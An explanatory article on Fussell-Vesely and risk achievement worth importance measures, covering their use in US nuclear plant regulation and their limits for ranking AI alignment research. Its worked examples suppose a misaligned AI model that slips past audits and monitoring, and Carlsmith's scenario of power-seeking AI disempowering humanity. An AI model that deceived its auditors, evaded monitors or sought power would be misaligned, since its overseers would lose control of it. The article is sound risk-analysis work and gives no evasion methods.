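# Limits of Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth for ranking alignment research

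## What Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth measure

Engineers use Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) to measure how much a system's total risk depends on each of its parts. Reliability theorists began developing such importance measures in the late 1960s, and nuclear safety analysts have used them heavily. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described FV and RAW as the commonly used measures. It added that the choice of definition is somewhat arbitrary and that different definitions give different insights about the same component.

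Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, and on catching them when they do not. A research direction is a line of work that somebody could fund, with uncertain results that may change one or more parts of the picture of how AI could cause harm. One direction might aim at training methods that make deceptive models rarer, another at better tests before release. A foundation, a government institute or a company's safety team usually has more proposals than money and qualified people, so it needs a way to rank them. Regulators of older technologies have the same difficulty, as the title of NRC's *Formal Methods of Decision Analysis Applied to Prioritization of Research* indicates. If an analyst has already described how an AI system could cause harm, with a probability for each step, then FV and RAW take almost no effort to calculate, and the resulting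 list looks much like a list of funding priorities.

### Risk models and minimal cut sets

A risk model is a logical structure of events with probabilities, from which an analyst calculates the probability of a defined harm. In engineering, the usual form is the fault tree. The harm, called the "top event", is at the top, and the logic gates below it show which combinations of failures would produce it. The basic events at the bottom are the elementary failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further, and the model assigns each one a probability. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of signalling at a railway level crossing in Morocco. The fault tree for the crossing has sixteen basic events, including failures of the alarms and the lights, a program error and human factors.

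Fault trees mostly use AND gates and OR gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. When the inputs are independent, the probability of an AND gate's output is the product of the input probabilities. The probability of an OR gate's output is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not occur. Two independent failures with a probability of 0.1 each therefore give an output probability of 0.01 through an AND gate and 0.19 through an OR gate.

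An analyst can work down through the tree's gates to reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together suffice for the harm, but no longer suffice if any one of them is removed. Longer cut sets indicate more protection, because every event in a set must occur for that set to cause the harm. An event that forms a cut set by itself is a single point of failure. Many of the events in cut sets are failures of safeguards, which are measures that must fail for the harm to occur.

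Importance measures also rely on the model being coherent, meaning that an additional failure never makes the harm less likely. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a NOT gate breaks this condition because it lets a working component contribute to the system's failure. In a coherent model, FV is never below 0 and RAW is never below 1.

### The four-event model

A small invented example shows how the measures behave. Its probabilities are made up and carry no evidence about any real AI system. The harm is some defined act of serious damage by a newly trained AI model, and there are four basic events:

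- M: the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. Probability 0.2.
- A: the audit before deployment misses the misalignment. Probability 0.5.
- D: monitoring in deployment misses the harmful act. Probability 0.1.
- E: harm occurs in internal use, while the developer's own staff run the model and neither the audit nor the deployment monitoring applies. Probability 0.02.

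Only a misaligned model can cause the harm, either through deployment, if audit and monitoring both fail, or through internal use. The minimal cut sets are therefore {M, A, D} and {M, E}. The set {M, A, E} is also sufficient for the harm, but it is not minimal because M and E are enough without A.

Writing each letter for its event's probability and R for the total risk, the model is:

R = M × (1 − (1 − A × D) × (1 − E))

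Audit and monitoring both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A misaligned model causes harm by at least one of the two routes with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069. Multiplying by the 0.2 chance of misalignment gives R = 0.0138, or about 1.4%.

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets, 0.01 for {M, A, D} and 0.004 for {M, E}, gives almost the same answer, 0.014. The excess of 0.0002 is the probability that both cut sets occur at once, which the sum counts twice.

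The arithmetic treats the four events as independent, which is a strong assumption about an AI system. A model that can fool an audit may well be better than average at fooling a monitor. If monitoring missed 15% instead of 10% of harmful acts by models that had slipped through the audit, R would rise by over a third, to 0.0187.

### Definitions and origins

Each measure compares the present risk, R, with the risk if one event's probability changed and the rest of the model stayed the same. R(0) is the risk if that event is impossible, and R(1) is the risk if it is certain.

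- Birnbaum importance = R(1) − R(0)
- Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) = (R − R(0)) / R
- Risk achievement worth (RAW) = R(1) / R
- Risk reduction worth = R / R(0)

Birnbaum importance is the oldest of these measures, proposed by the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum in 1969, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events*. It is the rate at which total risk changes with one event's probability (the partial derivative). In a model with independent events, this rate equals R(1) − R(0) because risk is a linear function of any single probability. An event's Birnbaum importance therefore depends only on the rest of the tree and not on the event's own probability, which Haugen and Rausand say some may regard as a weakness.

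*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) traces FV to work by Jerry Fussell and William Vesely in 1972 and places it among the measures that quantify a component's role in a failure that has already happened. For example, a maintenance team might use such a measure to decide which part of a broken machine to suspect. *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics* (Fussell, 1975) then gave engineers a simple method for calculating component importance along with system reliability. The method assumes independent failures and constant failure and repair rates, and its results always overstate the system's failure characteristics, usually very slightly.

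Risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth came out of nuclear regulation. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined them in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* to evaluate the importance of a reactor's containment and safety functions. Risk reduction worth measures a feature's importance in reducing risk further, and risk achievement worth measures its importance in keeping risk at its present level. Vesely and Davis followed the report with a journal article in 1985.

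Applied to the four-event model, the definitions give these values:

| Event | Probability | R(0) | R(1) | FV | RAW | Risk reduction worth | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, model misaligned | 0.2 | 0 | 0.069 | 1 | 5 | infinite | 0.069 |
| A, audit misses | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.0236 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 3.45 | 0.0196 |
| D, monitoring misses | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.102 | 0.71 | 7.4 | 3.45 | 0.098 |
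| E, harm in internal use | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 14.5 | 1.38 | 0.19 |

D illustrates how each row is calculated. If monitoring is perfect, the deployment route closes and only internal use remains, so R(0) = 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. If monitoring is absent, the deployment route depends on the audit alone and R(1) rises to 0.102. FV is then 0.0098 / 0.0138 = 0.71, and RAW is 0.102 / 0.0138 = 7.4.

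Risk reduction worth equals 1 / (1 − FV), so it contains the same information as FV and always ranks events in the same order. It is infinite for M because this model has no risk without misalignment.

Haugen and Rausand give a second definition of FV, as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the harm has occurred. This gives 0.01 / 0.0138 = 0.72 for A and D and 0.004 / 0.0138 = 0.29 for E, slightly above the 0.71 and 0.28 in the table. The values differ because, in rare cases, both cut sets occur together. The second definition then counts E because its cut set has occurred, but preventing E would not have prevented the harm, since the deployment route had also failed.

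Haugen and Rausand reserve the name FV for the cut-set version and call (R − R(0)) / R "criticality importance". *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) also discusses FV alongside a separately named measure, fractional contribution. Notation can also be misleading. In Ahmad and colleagues' formula for Birnbaum importance, 1 stands for a failed component, but their formulas for FV and the two worths are correct only if 1 stands for a working one. The choice of definition hardly matters for models with small probabilities. It begins to matter when cut sets often occur together, which is more likely in a model of AI risk with probabilities like 0.2 and 0.5 than in a reactor model of rare faults.

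### Why the two rankings disagree

FV ranks M first, A and D tied for second, and E last. RAW ranks E first, followed by D, M and A. E contributes least to present risk, but risk would rise the most if E were certain to occur.

The straight-line property explains the reversal. Write p for an event's probability and B for its Birnbaum importance. Making the event impossible lowers risk by p × B, and making it certain raises risk by (1 − p) × B. Dividing both by R gives:

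FV = p × B / R

RAW − 1 = (1 − p) × B / R

The second quantity therefore equals the first multiplied by (1 − p) / p, the odds against the event. For A, with even odds, the factor is 1, so an FV of 0.71 corresponds to a RAW of 1.71. The factor is 4 for M, 9 for D and 49 for E. RAW is high for things that seldom go wrong but would be very harmful if they always did, while FV is high for things that go wrong often enough, and where failure matters enough, to account for much of the harm that the model currently predicts.

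The audit and the monitoring show most clearly how FV and RAW differ. Both belong only to the same cut set, so perfecting either one removes the same 0.0098 of risk, and their FV is identical. But the audit misses half of misaligned models, so abolishing it would only double the chance of failure along the deployment route, from 0.05 to 0.1. The monitoring stops nine harmful acts in ten, so abolishing it would multiply the same chance by ten. The audit therefore has a RAW of 1.7 and the monitoring 7.4, because RAW depends on how well a safeguard works today, and removing a mediocre one adds little risk.

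E has a high RAW because it is in the short cut set. If harm in internal use became certain, every misaligned model would cause harm regardless of the audit and monitoring, raising risk from 0.0138 to 0.2. At its actual probability of 0.02, E accounts for little of the risk. An engineer responsible for keeping the system as safe as it is would watch E closely and could reasonably ignore the audit, while one looking for the source of most of the present risk would do the reverse.

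FV values for different events can overlap, which matters to anyone dividing a budget in proportion to them. Xiao and Chen (2024), in *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation*, describe FV as the proportion of the top event's total probability attributable to a particular basic event. That is accurate enough for one event at a time, but in the four-event model the proportions add up to 2.7, because harm by way of deployment counts in full towards each of M, A and D. Game theorists know this as the problem of dividing a joint payoff among players who could not have earned it separately. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, extended their comparison of reliability measures to the values that game theory uses for such divisions.

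The rankings also depend on the probabilities, which for AI are often little better than informed guesses. Szajowski and Średnicka describe structural importance, a variant for when only a system's layout is known. One version counts the combinations of the other events in which an event decides the outcome. In the four-event model, M is decisive in 5 of the 8 combinations, E in 3, and A and D in 1 each. M therefore ranks first on layout alone, but when Birnbaum importance is calculated for the same model with the invented probabilities, E ranks first and M third.

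### What a research funder would still need

Lambert (1975) wrote his doctoral thesis, *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, while these measures were being developed. He compares an importance ranking to a sensitivity analysis for finding a system's weaknesses, and covers Birnbaum's measure and what he calls the "Vesely-Fussell" definition. For improving a design, he proposes a separate expression, the "upgrading function", which he claims is the appropriate measure for that task. He therefore already saw finding a weakness and choosing an upgrade as different calculations.

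Vesely and colleagues also recommended risk reduction worth for deciding which features to improve, and RAW for deciding which features matter most in reliability assurance and maintenance. Under that division, E's RAW of 14.5 is a reason to guard whatever now keeps internal use safe. It does not show whether research could make internal use safer still. Since E contributes about a quarter of present risk, such research could remove at most that share.

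FV comes closer to a funder's concerns because it describes a reduction in risk, but only the reduction from eliminating an event completely. Every cut set contains M, so its FV is 1 whether the probability of misalignment is 0.9 or 0.001. A funder who ranked by FV would put work on M at the top in either case, without learning whether any project on offer could make M less likely, by how much, or at what cost. A and D both score 0.71, and would still score the same if there were an obvious way to halve the audit's miss rate and no idea how to improve the monitoring.

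Birnbaum importance is of some direct use in planning research that improves estimates. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting a fault-tree analysis with rough probabilities, calculating Birnbaum importance, and then devoting most of the effort to getting better data on the events that score highest. In the four-event model, an error of 0.01 in the probability of E changes total risk by 0.0019, or 14%. The same error in A changes it by about 1.4%. An analyst with time to study only one should study E, at least if both guesses are equally rough in absolute terms.

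Birnbaum also considered a problem close to the funder's. He supposed that an engineer could improve any component of a system through research and development, each at a known cost that rises with the reliability achieved, and asked which spending would most increase system reliability per unit of cost. For small improvements, he concluded that the money should go to the component with the highest ratio of importance to marginal cost. In the four-event model, D has five times the Birnbaum importance of A, so the money would go to monitoring under this rule unless a small reduction in its miss rate cost more than five times as much as an equal reduction in the audit's. The rule needs a cost curve for every component. A pump manufacturer can draw one from years of test records, but someone funding research on how to audit AI models that do not exist yet has to guess how much an improvement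 would cost and whether the spending would produce one.

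## How nuclear regulators rank reactor components

Operators of US nuclear plants use FV and RAW to decide which parts need the strictest quality rules. This decision is narrower than a research funder's, because the plant already exists and its parts are known.

The NRC uses the term "special treatment" for requirements that, according to its *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, give more assurance than normal industrial practice that equipment will do its job. They include extra testing, quality assurance and record-keeping. For decades they applied to a component if it was "safety-related", meaning that the plant relied on it to withstand a fixed list of accidents. Regulators drew up that list before they had data from operating plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), written for the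 US industry ("SSC" stands for structures, systems and components), says later risk models showed that some safety-related equipment matters little to safety and that some other equipment matters a good deal.

### Sorting components under 10 CFR 50.69

NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) gave plants a voluntary alternative, known by its place in the federal regulations as 10 CFR 50.69. The current text, in the eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, keeps the old division and crosses it with a new one based on safety significance. This produces four classes:

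- RISC-1: safety-related and safety-significant
- RISC-2: not safety-related, but safety-significant
- RISC-3: safety-related, but of low safety significance
- RISC-4: neither

Operators benefit most from RISC-3, because the rule removes many special requirements for components in that class. Operators must still inspect and test these components and have reasonable confidence that they will work in an accident.

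The guideline sets out how to do the sorting. It starts from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for a risk model. The main result of such a model is the core damage frequency, which is how often per year of operation the model predicts an accident that damages the reactor core. A second result is the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material. The analyst calculates FV and RAW for each component against both results, and flags the component as a candidate for high safety significance if it exceeds any one of three limits:

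- FV above 0.005, added up over all the ways in which the component can fail
- RAW above 2 for any single failure of the component
- RAW above 20 for any common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several similar components together

The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a valve with three failure modes of its own and three that it shares with neighbouring valves. None of the six reaches the FV limit of 0.005, but they add up to about 0.011, which is enough to flag the valve. The valve's own RAW of 1.7 is too low to flag it, but the RAW for all three valves failing to open together is 54, which would also flag it.

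These limits are only a first screen, and a component that stays under all of them goes on to sensitivity studies. The analyst recalculates its importance with the probabilities of human error and common-cause failure at the high and low ends of their plausible ranges, and then with no equipment out of service for maintenance. The analyst also considers fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods. Safety-related equipment is also checked separately for defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent barriers against an accident. A panel of plant experts then reviews the results. The rule requires the panel to have expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering.

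The panel can move a component up to high significance based on operating experience, but it cannot move one down if the main model of internal accidents or the defence-in-depth check has flagged it. It can, however, send a component back for a new evaluation if it thinks the first was faulty. A mistaken flag therefore leads to some unnecessary testing for the operator, while a component that the screen wrongly passes has several more chances to be caught. A rough number is good enough for this purpose, because nobody has to know whether one valve matters 10% more than another.

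Before the plant relaxes the rules for low-significance components, the analyst calculates how much total risk would rise if all of them became less reliable at the same time, for example by a factor of 3 to 5. If the increase exceeds the acceptance guidelines in NRC's *RG 1.174*, a regulatory guide on risk-informed changes to plants, the analyst may have to lower the FV limit, perhaps to 0.0025, and sort the components again.

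### The South Texas Project

The South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, tried this approach before the rule existed. Its operator began categorising systems in February 1998 and applied for an exemption from special treatment in July 1999, as a prototype for the NRC's planned regulation. It used four levels of significance: high, medium, low and none. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999) explains that the two lowest levels contained parts such as vents and drains, which support a safety system without affecting its main function. The operator concluded that many of its safety-related components contributed very little to core damage frequency, while a few components not classed as safety-related were significant.

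STP then moved components of low or no significance to normal industrial and commercial practice, and considered extra measures for components of medium or high significance that had never been safety-related. In August 2001 NRC staff found the process acceptable, noting that it combined probabilities with deterministic engineering judgement and addressed aggregate risk. George Apostolakis, then chairman of the advisory committee, warned that the South Texas application might not be an adequate template for other plants because so much depended on the particular plant.

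### The advisory committee's objections

While South Texas was still revising its application, the NRC's commissioners asked their advisory committee to evaluate the importance measures and suggest additions or alternatives. The speaker who opened a subcommittee meeting in September 1999 said, according to the NRC transcript, "I am not sure that we all understand what these measures mean".

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied in February 2000 that it believed the best way to make a risk-informed decision is to calculate how each option would change core damage frequency or the frequency of large, early releases. It accepted importance measures for decisions about special treatment because that calculation is hard to do for them. Nobody had quantified how much less reliable a pump becomes when its owner stops applying nuclear-grade quality assurance to it.

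The letter then lists three limitations. Analysts usually calculate importance for one component at a time, although some decisions affect whole groups, and a group can matter even if none of its members matters individually. The results also depend on the scope and quality of the model. If a model covers fires, human performance or low-power operation poorly, it also distorts the importance of everything else in it.

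The committee's remaining objection was to the thresholds. In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2, or if FV alone exceeded 0.1, or RAW alone exceeded 100. Other applications used different numbers, and some plants gave more weight to RAW than to FV. The committee wrote that the relationship of these choices to core damage frequency was unknown. The choice of thresholds can change how a component is classified. The valve in the industry guideline has an FV of 0.011, which is enough to flag it under the guideline. But its RAW is only 1.7, so it would not count as highly significant under the criteria quoted in the letter, which require a RAW above 2 at that level of FV.

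The committee wanted the expert panel to know the limitations of FV and RAW, and to receive sensitivity analyses, results from alternative methods and an estimate of the effect on core damage frequency. It did not recommend abandoning either measure. The 2005 industry guideline contains versions of most of what the committee wanted, including the final test in which all low-significance components deteriorate together.

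### Single components and groups

Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) had already raised the objection about groups in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*. They reported that the importance of single components has no simple relationship to the importance of a group, and argued that some of the common measures therefore do not realistically show how sensitive total risk is to changes in its inputs. Vesely, who had helped to create both FV and RAW, responded in the same journal, and Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) replied in *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'*. The advisory committee referred its readers to both Vesely and Cheok and colleagues for detailed discussion of what the measures convey and where they fail.

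The four-event model shows why the FVs of individual events have no simple relationship to the FV of the group. The FVs of the audit (A) and the monitoring (D) add up to 1.42, but perfecting both would reduce risk by only 71%. Perfecting either one alone would reduce it just as much, because that closes the deployment route and leaves nothing for the other to prevent.

For events on different routes, the sum is slightly too low. D and E have FVs of 0.710 and 0.275, a total of 0.985, but eliminating both removes all of the risk, so the FV of the pair is 1. The missing 0.015 comes from the rare cases in which both routes fail at once. Adding up the FVs of a single valve's failure modes, as the guideline does, likewise causes little error, because the modes are alternative ways for the valve to fail and so seldom belong to the same minimal cut set.

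RAW can miss a group's importance in a more dangerous way. Removing the audit alone would add 0.7 times the present risk, and removing the monitoring alone would add 6.4 times. Removing both would let every misaligned model cause harm and add 13.5 times the present risk, almost double the sum of the separate increases. The gap widens with more backups, because each safeguard looks dispensable when the others are assumed to work.

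Many minor components can also fall below the FV limit. Two hundred components with an FV of 0.004 each would all do so, but together they would account for about 80% of the risk if they belonged to separate cut sets. The NRC acknowledges in its guidance that every part of an important system can rank as unimportant under single-event measures, and says that importance has no widely accepted definition for a system or group. It tells plants to find suitable group measures or choose component thresholds with groups in mind, and in either case to demonstrate the cumulative effect of the change.

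Adding FVs works well for small changes. If the miss rates of the audit and the monitoring each fell by 1% of their present values, adding the FVs would give a predicted reduction in total risk of 1.42%, close to the exact figure of 1.41%. FV is inaccurate for groups when the changes are large. Interactions between partial improvements are a further complication for a funder who supports several projects.

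### When total risk is low

FV and RAW are ratios, so they don't measure the total risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards illustrated this in October 1999 with a simple plant. An initiating event, such as a loss of power, happens once in a hundred years, and the single protection system fails once in a hundred demands. Core damage frequency is therefore 1 in 10,000 per year. The protection system has an FV of 1, because every accident involves its failure, and a RAW of 100.

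Now suppose the owner adds a second, independent protection system that also fails once in a hundred demands. Core damage frequency falls to 1 in a million per year, but the first system still has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 100, even though the plant relies on it far less than before. The committee thought expert panels needed to understand that FV and RAW are insensitive to this kind of change.

Conversely, if the same simple plant also has an earthquake risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, which the protection system cannot reduce, the system's FV falls from 1 to 0.09 and its RAW from 100 to 10, even though the system itself has not changed. The committee added that estimates for earthquakes and other external hazards often used cruder and more pessimistic methods, so a conservative guess in one part of the model could make well-understood equipment elsewhere look unimportant. To address this, plants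 following the industry guideline assess each hazard separately before combining the results. If an overly cautious flooding estimate dominates the internal model, the analyst calculates importance twice, with and without it.

The same thing would happen in a model of AI risk. If the probability of misalignment in the four-event model were 0.002 instead of 0.2, total risk would be a hundred times lower, but the FV and RAW of A, D and E would be the same. Halving the audit's miss rate would lower total risk by 0.0049 in the original model and by 0.000049 in the safer one. A funder comparing that project with work on another danger would need those absolute figures.

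Cheok and colleagues concluded, in a passage the advisory committee quoted, that a universal FV threshold makes no sense if the aim is to control the absolute change in risk. Under NRC guidance, too, the criteria should depend on a plant's baseline risk. A RAW of 2 means an increase of 1 in 10,000 per year at a plant whose core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year, but only 1 in 100 million per year at a plant whose frequency is 1 in 100 million per year. An absolute criterion avoids the problem by limiting R(1), or the increase R(1) − R, instead of the ratio of either to R.

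### Starting from what keeps the plant safe

By 2000 some plants had replaced importance measures for this purpose with top event prevention analysis. This method starts from success paths, which are combinations of events that are enough to prevent the accident. Analysts had used it to choose which check valves and air-operated valves to test. The advisory committee said the approach might have desirable defence-in-depth characteristics.

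The four-event model has three minimal success paths, each of which is enough to prevent the harm: the AI model is not misaligned, internal use stays safe and the audit works, or internal use stays safe and the monitoring works. Protecting any one of these paths would guarantee at least one working barrier on every route to the harm. Guaranteeing two barriers on every route would require protecting against M and E, plus either A or D. The method therefore shows that the audit and the monitoring are substitutes, which cannot be inferred from their equal FVs of 0.71.

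Robert Youngblood's prevention worth also starts from what keeps the plant safe, and credits an element for its part in preventing accidents. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), by contrast, can fall when a safeguard improves. If the monitoring in the four-event model missed only one harmful act in a thousand, its FV would drop from 0.71 to 0.02, although it would prevent more harm than before. Its risk achievement worth (RAW) would rise to 25 and reflect its value, but only if no second monitor backed it up.

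Both methods help an operator choose among protections it knows how to provide, such as keeping a valve reliable by testing it more often. A research funder cannot similarly choose the success path in which the model is not misaligned, because the purpose of the research is to find out how to achieve it. Youngblood and colleagues later wrote about research priorities for the NRC, in support of licensing advanced reactor designs. They treated prioritisation as a special case of decision-making and applied formal decision analysis to it.

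### Why the screen works for valves

FV and RAW are mathematically sound for the job regulators gave them. Since total risk is a linear function of each event's probability, multiplying one probability by k raises total risk by a fraction (k − 1) × FV. If a component just under the FV limit of 0.005 became three times as likely to fail, core damage frequency would rise by 1%, and if it became five times as likely, by 2%. If its RAW is below 2, losing it completely would less than double the risk. An analyst can therefore set a component aside without knowing exactly how relaxed rules will affect it, provided that the effect is within those bounds. The last test checks the combined effect of all low-significance components deteriorating at once.

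The bounds are also realistic for a plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute points out that an operator would notice a large rise in failures through its corrective-action programme long before a whole population of components became several times less reliable. The rule also requires operators to review plant changes and operating experience at least every two refuelling outages, and to update the model and the categories where necessary.

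Large improvements make the ranking out of date. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, note that critical components are given priority partly to make them more reliable, which changes the importance measures. In the four-event model, research that cut the monitoring's miss rate from 10% to 2% would lower the FV of both A and D from 0.71 to 0.33. It would raise the FV of E, internal use, from 0.28 to 0.66, moving it from last place to second, behind misalignment. Even before that improvement, the nuclear FV limit would not rule out any of the four events, since each has an FV more than fifty times the limit. The limit was designed to pick out the few important parts among hundreds or thousands, but a sketch of how an AI system could cause harm usually has only a handful of events.

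| Condition | A reactor valve | A research direction |
|---|---|---|
| The part is already in the risk model | Holds for most valves; the panel considers the rest | Often fails: research may produce a safeguard that has no event in the model, and so no FV or RAW |
| The possible change has a known limit | Holds: the plant tests a deterioration of 3 to 5 times | Fails: a project may achieve nothing or transform a safeguard |
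| The direction of the change is known | Holds: lighter rules may make the valve less reliable | Partly holds: research can have harmful side effects |
| Past performance gives the probabilities | Mostly holds: US plants had over 2,700 reactor-years of experience by 2005 | Mostly fails: the probabilities are often expert guesses |
| The decision affects one part at a time | Partly holds: common-cause limits and a joint test cover groups | Often fails: one result may change several events |
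| The rest of the system stays much the same | Holds between regular reviews | Fails if AI systems change before the results arrive |
| A yes-or-no answer is enough | Holds: the valve needs special treatment or it does not | Fails: a funder must compare the size of benefits with their cost |
| Later checks can catch a mistake | Holds: a panel, testing and monitoring follow | Partly holds: a funder can stop a poor project but may never learn what a rejected one would have found |

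## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents one of the most widely discussed models of catastrophe from AI. It treats the six premises of an existing argument as events and gives each a probability. Joe Carlsmith drafted it in 2021, when he was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Power-seeking here means that an AI system gains and keeps power in ways its designers did not intend. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, most obviously by killing everyone.

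| Premise | Probability | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, developers can feasibly build AI systems that combine advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 1 | 2.5 |
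| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

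Carlsmith's published estimate was about 5%, which he raised to over 10% a year later, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report by other writers. The original numbers predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, but other analysts kept using his model's structure. In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow searched forum archives for models with explicit steps and probabilities. The resulting essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, lists eleven: Carlsmith's and ten by reviewers who put their own numbers into much the same model.

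### FV and RAW in a pure product

As a fault tree, the argument is one AND gate with six inputs. Its only minimal cut set contains all six premises, so each premise has an FV of 1, as misalignment does in the four-event model. FV therefore cannot rank the premises, whatever their probabilities.

RAW does rank the premises, from least to most probable, because making a premise certain replaces its probability p with 1, which multiplies the total by 1/p. Premises 3 and 5, which Carlsmith thought least likely, come first, and the one he was nearly sure of comes last. Birnbaum importance is R/p in this model, so it gives the same order.

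Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to 10% but, as *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* points out, did not publish the changes to individual premises. Suppose he had changed only premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, raising it from 0.40 to 0.80. Total risk would double to 10.3%, and the RAW of premise 3 would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. A funder who ranked by RAW would then give alignment difficulty a lower priority because Carlsmith had become more pessimistic about it.

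Because total risk is the product of the six premises' probabilities, cutting any one of them by 10% cuts total risk by 10%. A project that lowered premise 3 from 0.40 to 0.36, a 10% cut, would reduce total risk by 0.005. A project on safer deployment that lowered premise 4 from 0.65 to 0.455, a 30% cut, would reduce it by 0.015, even though premise 3 has the higher RAW. Neither Fussell-Vesely importance nor RAW includes the size of these cuts, so neither can be used to tell which project would reduce risk more.

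Alignment researchers may also be unable to change some premises. They have little influence over the commercial incentives in premise 2. Premise 6 is largely a judgement about how bad a world run by AI systems would be, and more study might change that judgement without making the world safer. Both premises have an FV of 1, the same as the premises about alignment and deployment.

### How the choice of premises changes the ranking

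The argument can be divided into more or fewer than six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto a different list, in which misalignment and power-seeking are separate claims and situational awareness is a precondition. A system has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Participants in a later workshop on Carlsmith's model suggested splitting premise 3 into how likely people are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. Other analysts have proposed merging premises 1 and 2 into one question about when advanced AI arrives, and premises 4 to 6 into one about takeover.

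Splitting or merging premises can reorder the RAW values even if nobody's beliefs change. In the table below, the split version breaks premise 3, which has a probability of 0.40, into two steps with invented probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The merged version multiplies Carlsmith's own figures. Total risk is 5.1% in every version.

| Version | RAW of feasibility and incentives | RAW of alignment difficulty | RAW of the steps from deployment to catastrophe | Ranked first |
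|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 1.54 and 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.54, 2.5 and 1.05 | Alignment difficulty and growth to disempowerment, tied |
| Premise 3 split | 1.54 and 1.25 | 1.25 and 2 | 1.54, 2.5 and 1.05 | Growth to disempowerment |
| Three premises | 1.92 | 2.5 | 4.05 | Takeover |

When an analyst merges two steps of a product, their RAWs multiply. Splitting a step divides its RAW between the parts, so describing a subject in more detail lowers the rank of each part. The nuclear limit of 2 for RAW would flag premise 3 as Carlsmith wrote it but neither half of the split version. FV has the opposite fault. It remains 1 for every step, so each split gives the subject another entry with the maximum score.

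Some critics objected to the structure of Carlsmith's model, which requires six things to go wrong before there is a catastrophe. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects alignment to be extremely difficult, argued in 2022 that several things must all go right to avoid one. Many groups are trying to build advanced AI, and he thinks any of them could cause the disaster. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier dangers without a complete plan, and that a list of necessary conditions ignores people's ability to succeed by improvising.

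Restating Carlsmith's premises in the negative would not settle this, because "humanity survives if any of the six is false" is still the same model. Soares's claim needs a different one, with an OR gate. Suppose that survival requires a technical solution to alignment, careful deployment decisions and coordination between developers, and that these fail independently with invented probabilities of 0.03, 0.015 and 0.007. Total risk is then:

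R = 1 − 0.97 × 0.985 × 0.993 = 0.051

The total is again about 5.1%, but each failure is now a minimal cut set by itself. If any one of them is certain, so is the catastrophe, so all three have a RAW of 1/0.051, or about 19.5. The FVs are 0.57 for alignment, 0.28 for deployment and 0.13 for coordination. RAW therefore no longer distinguishes the failures, while FV ranks them by their current probability. A funder who relied on FV would get no ranking from Carlsmith's structure and a clear one from Soares's, even though the total risk is the same. Nobody knows which structure is closer to the truth, so a proposal that looks good in several is a safer choice than one that depends on a single model.

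Carlsmith believed that his six premises did not cover all of the risk. On the forum page for his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter quotes him as willing to add "a percentage point or two" for scenarios that do not fit every premise. In his reply, Carlsmith gives the examples of developers deploying a misaligned system by accident, even though it did not look attractive to deploy, or building one out of scientific curiosity. He thought that premises 4 to 6 would hold in practically any such scenario, so the premises likely to fail were 2 and 3.

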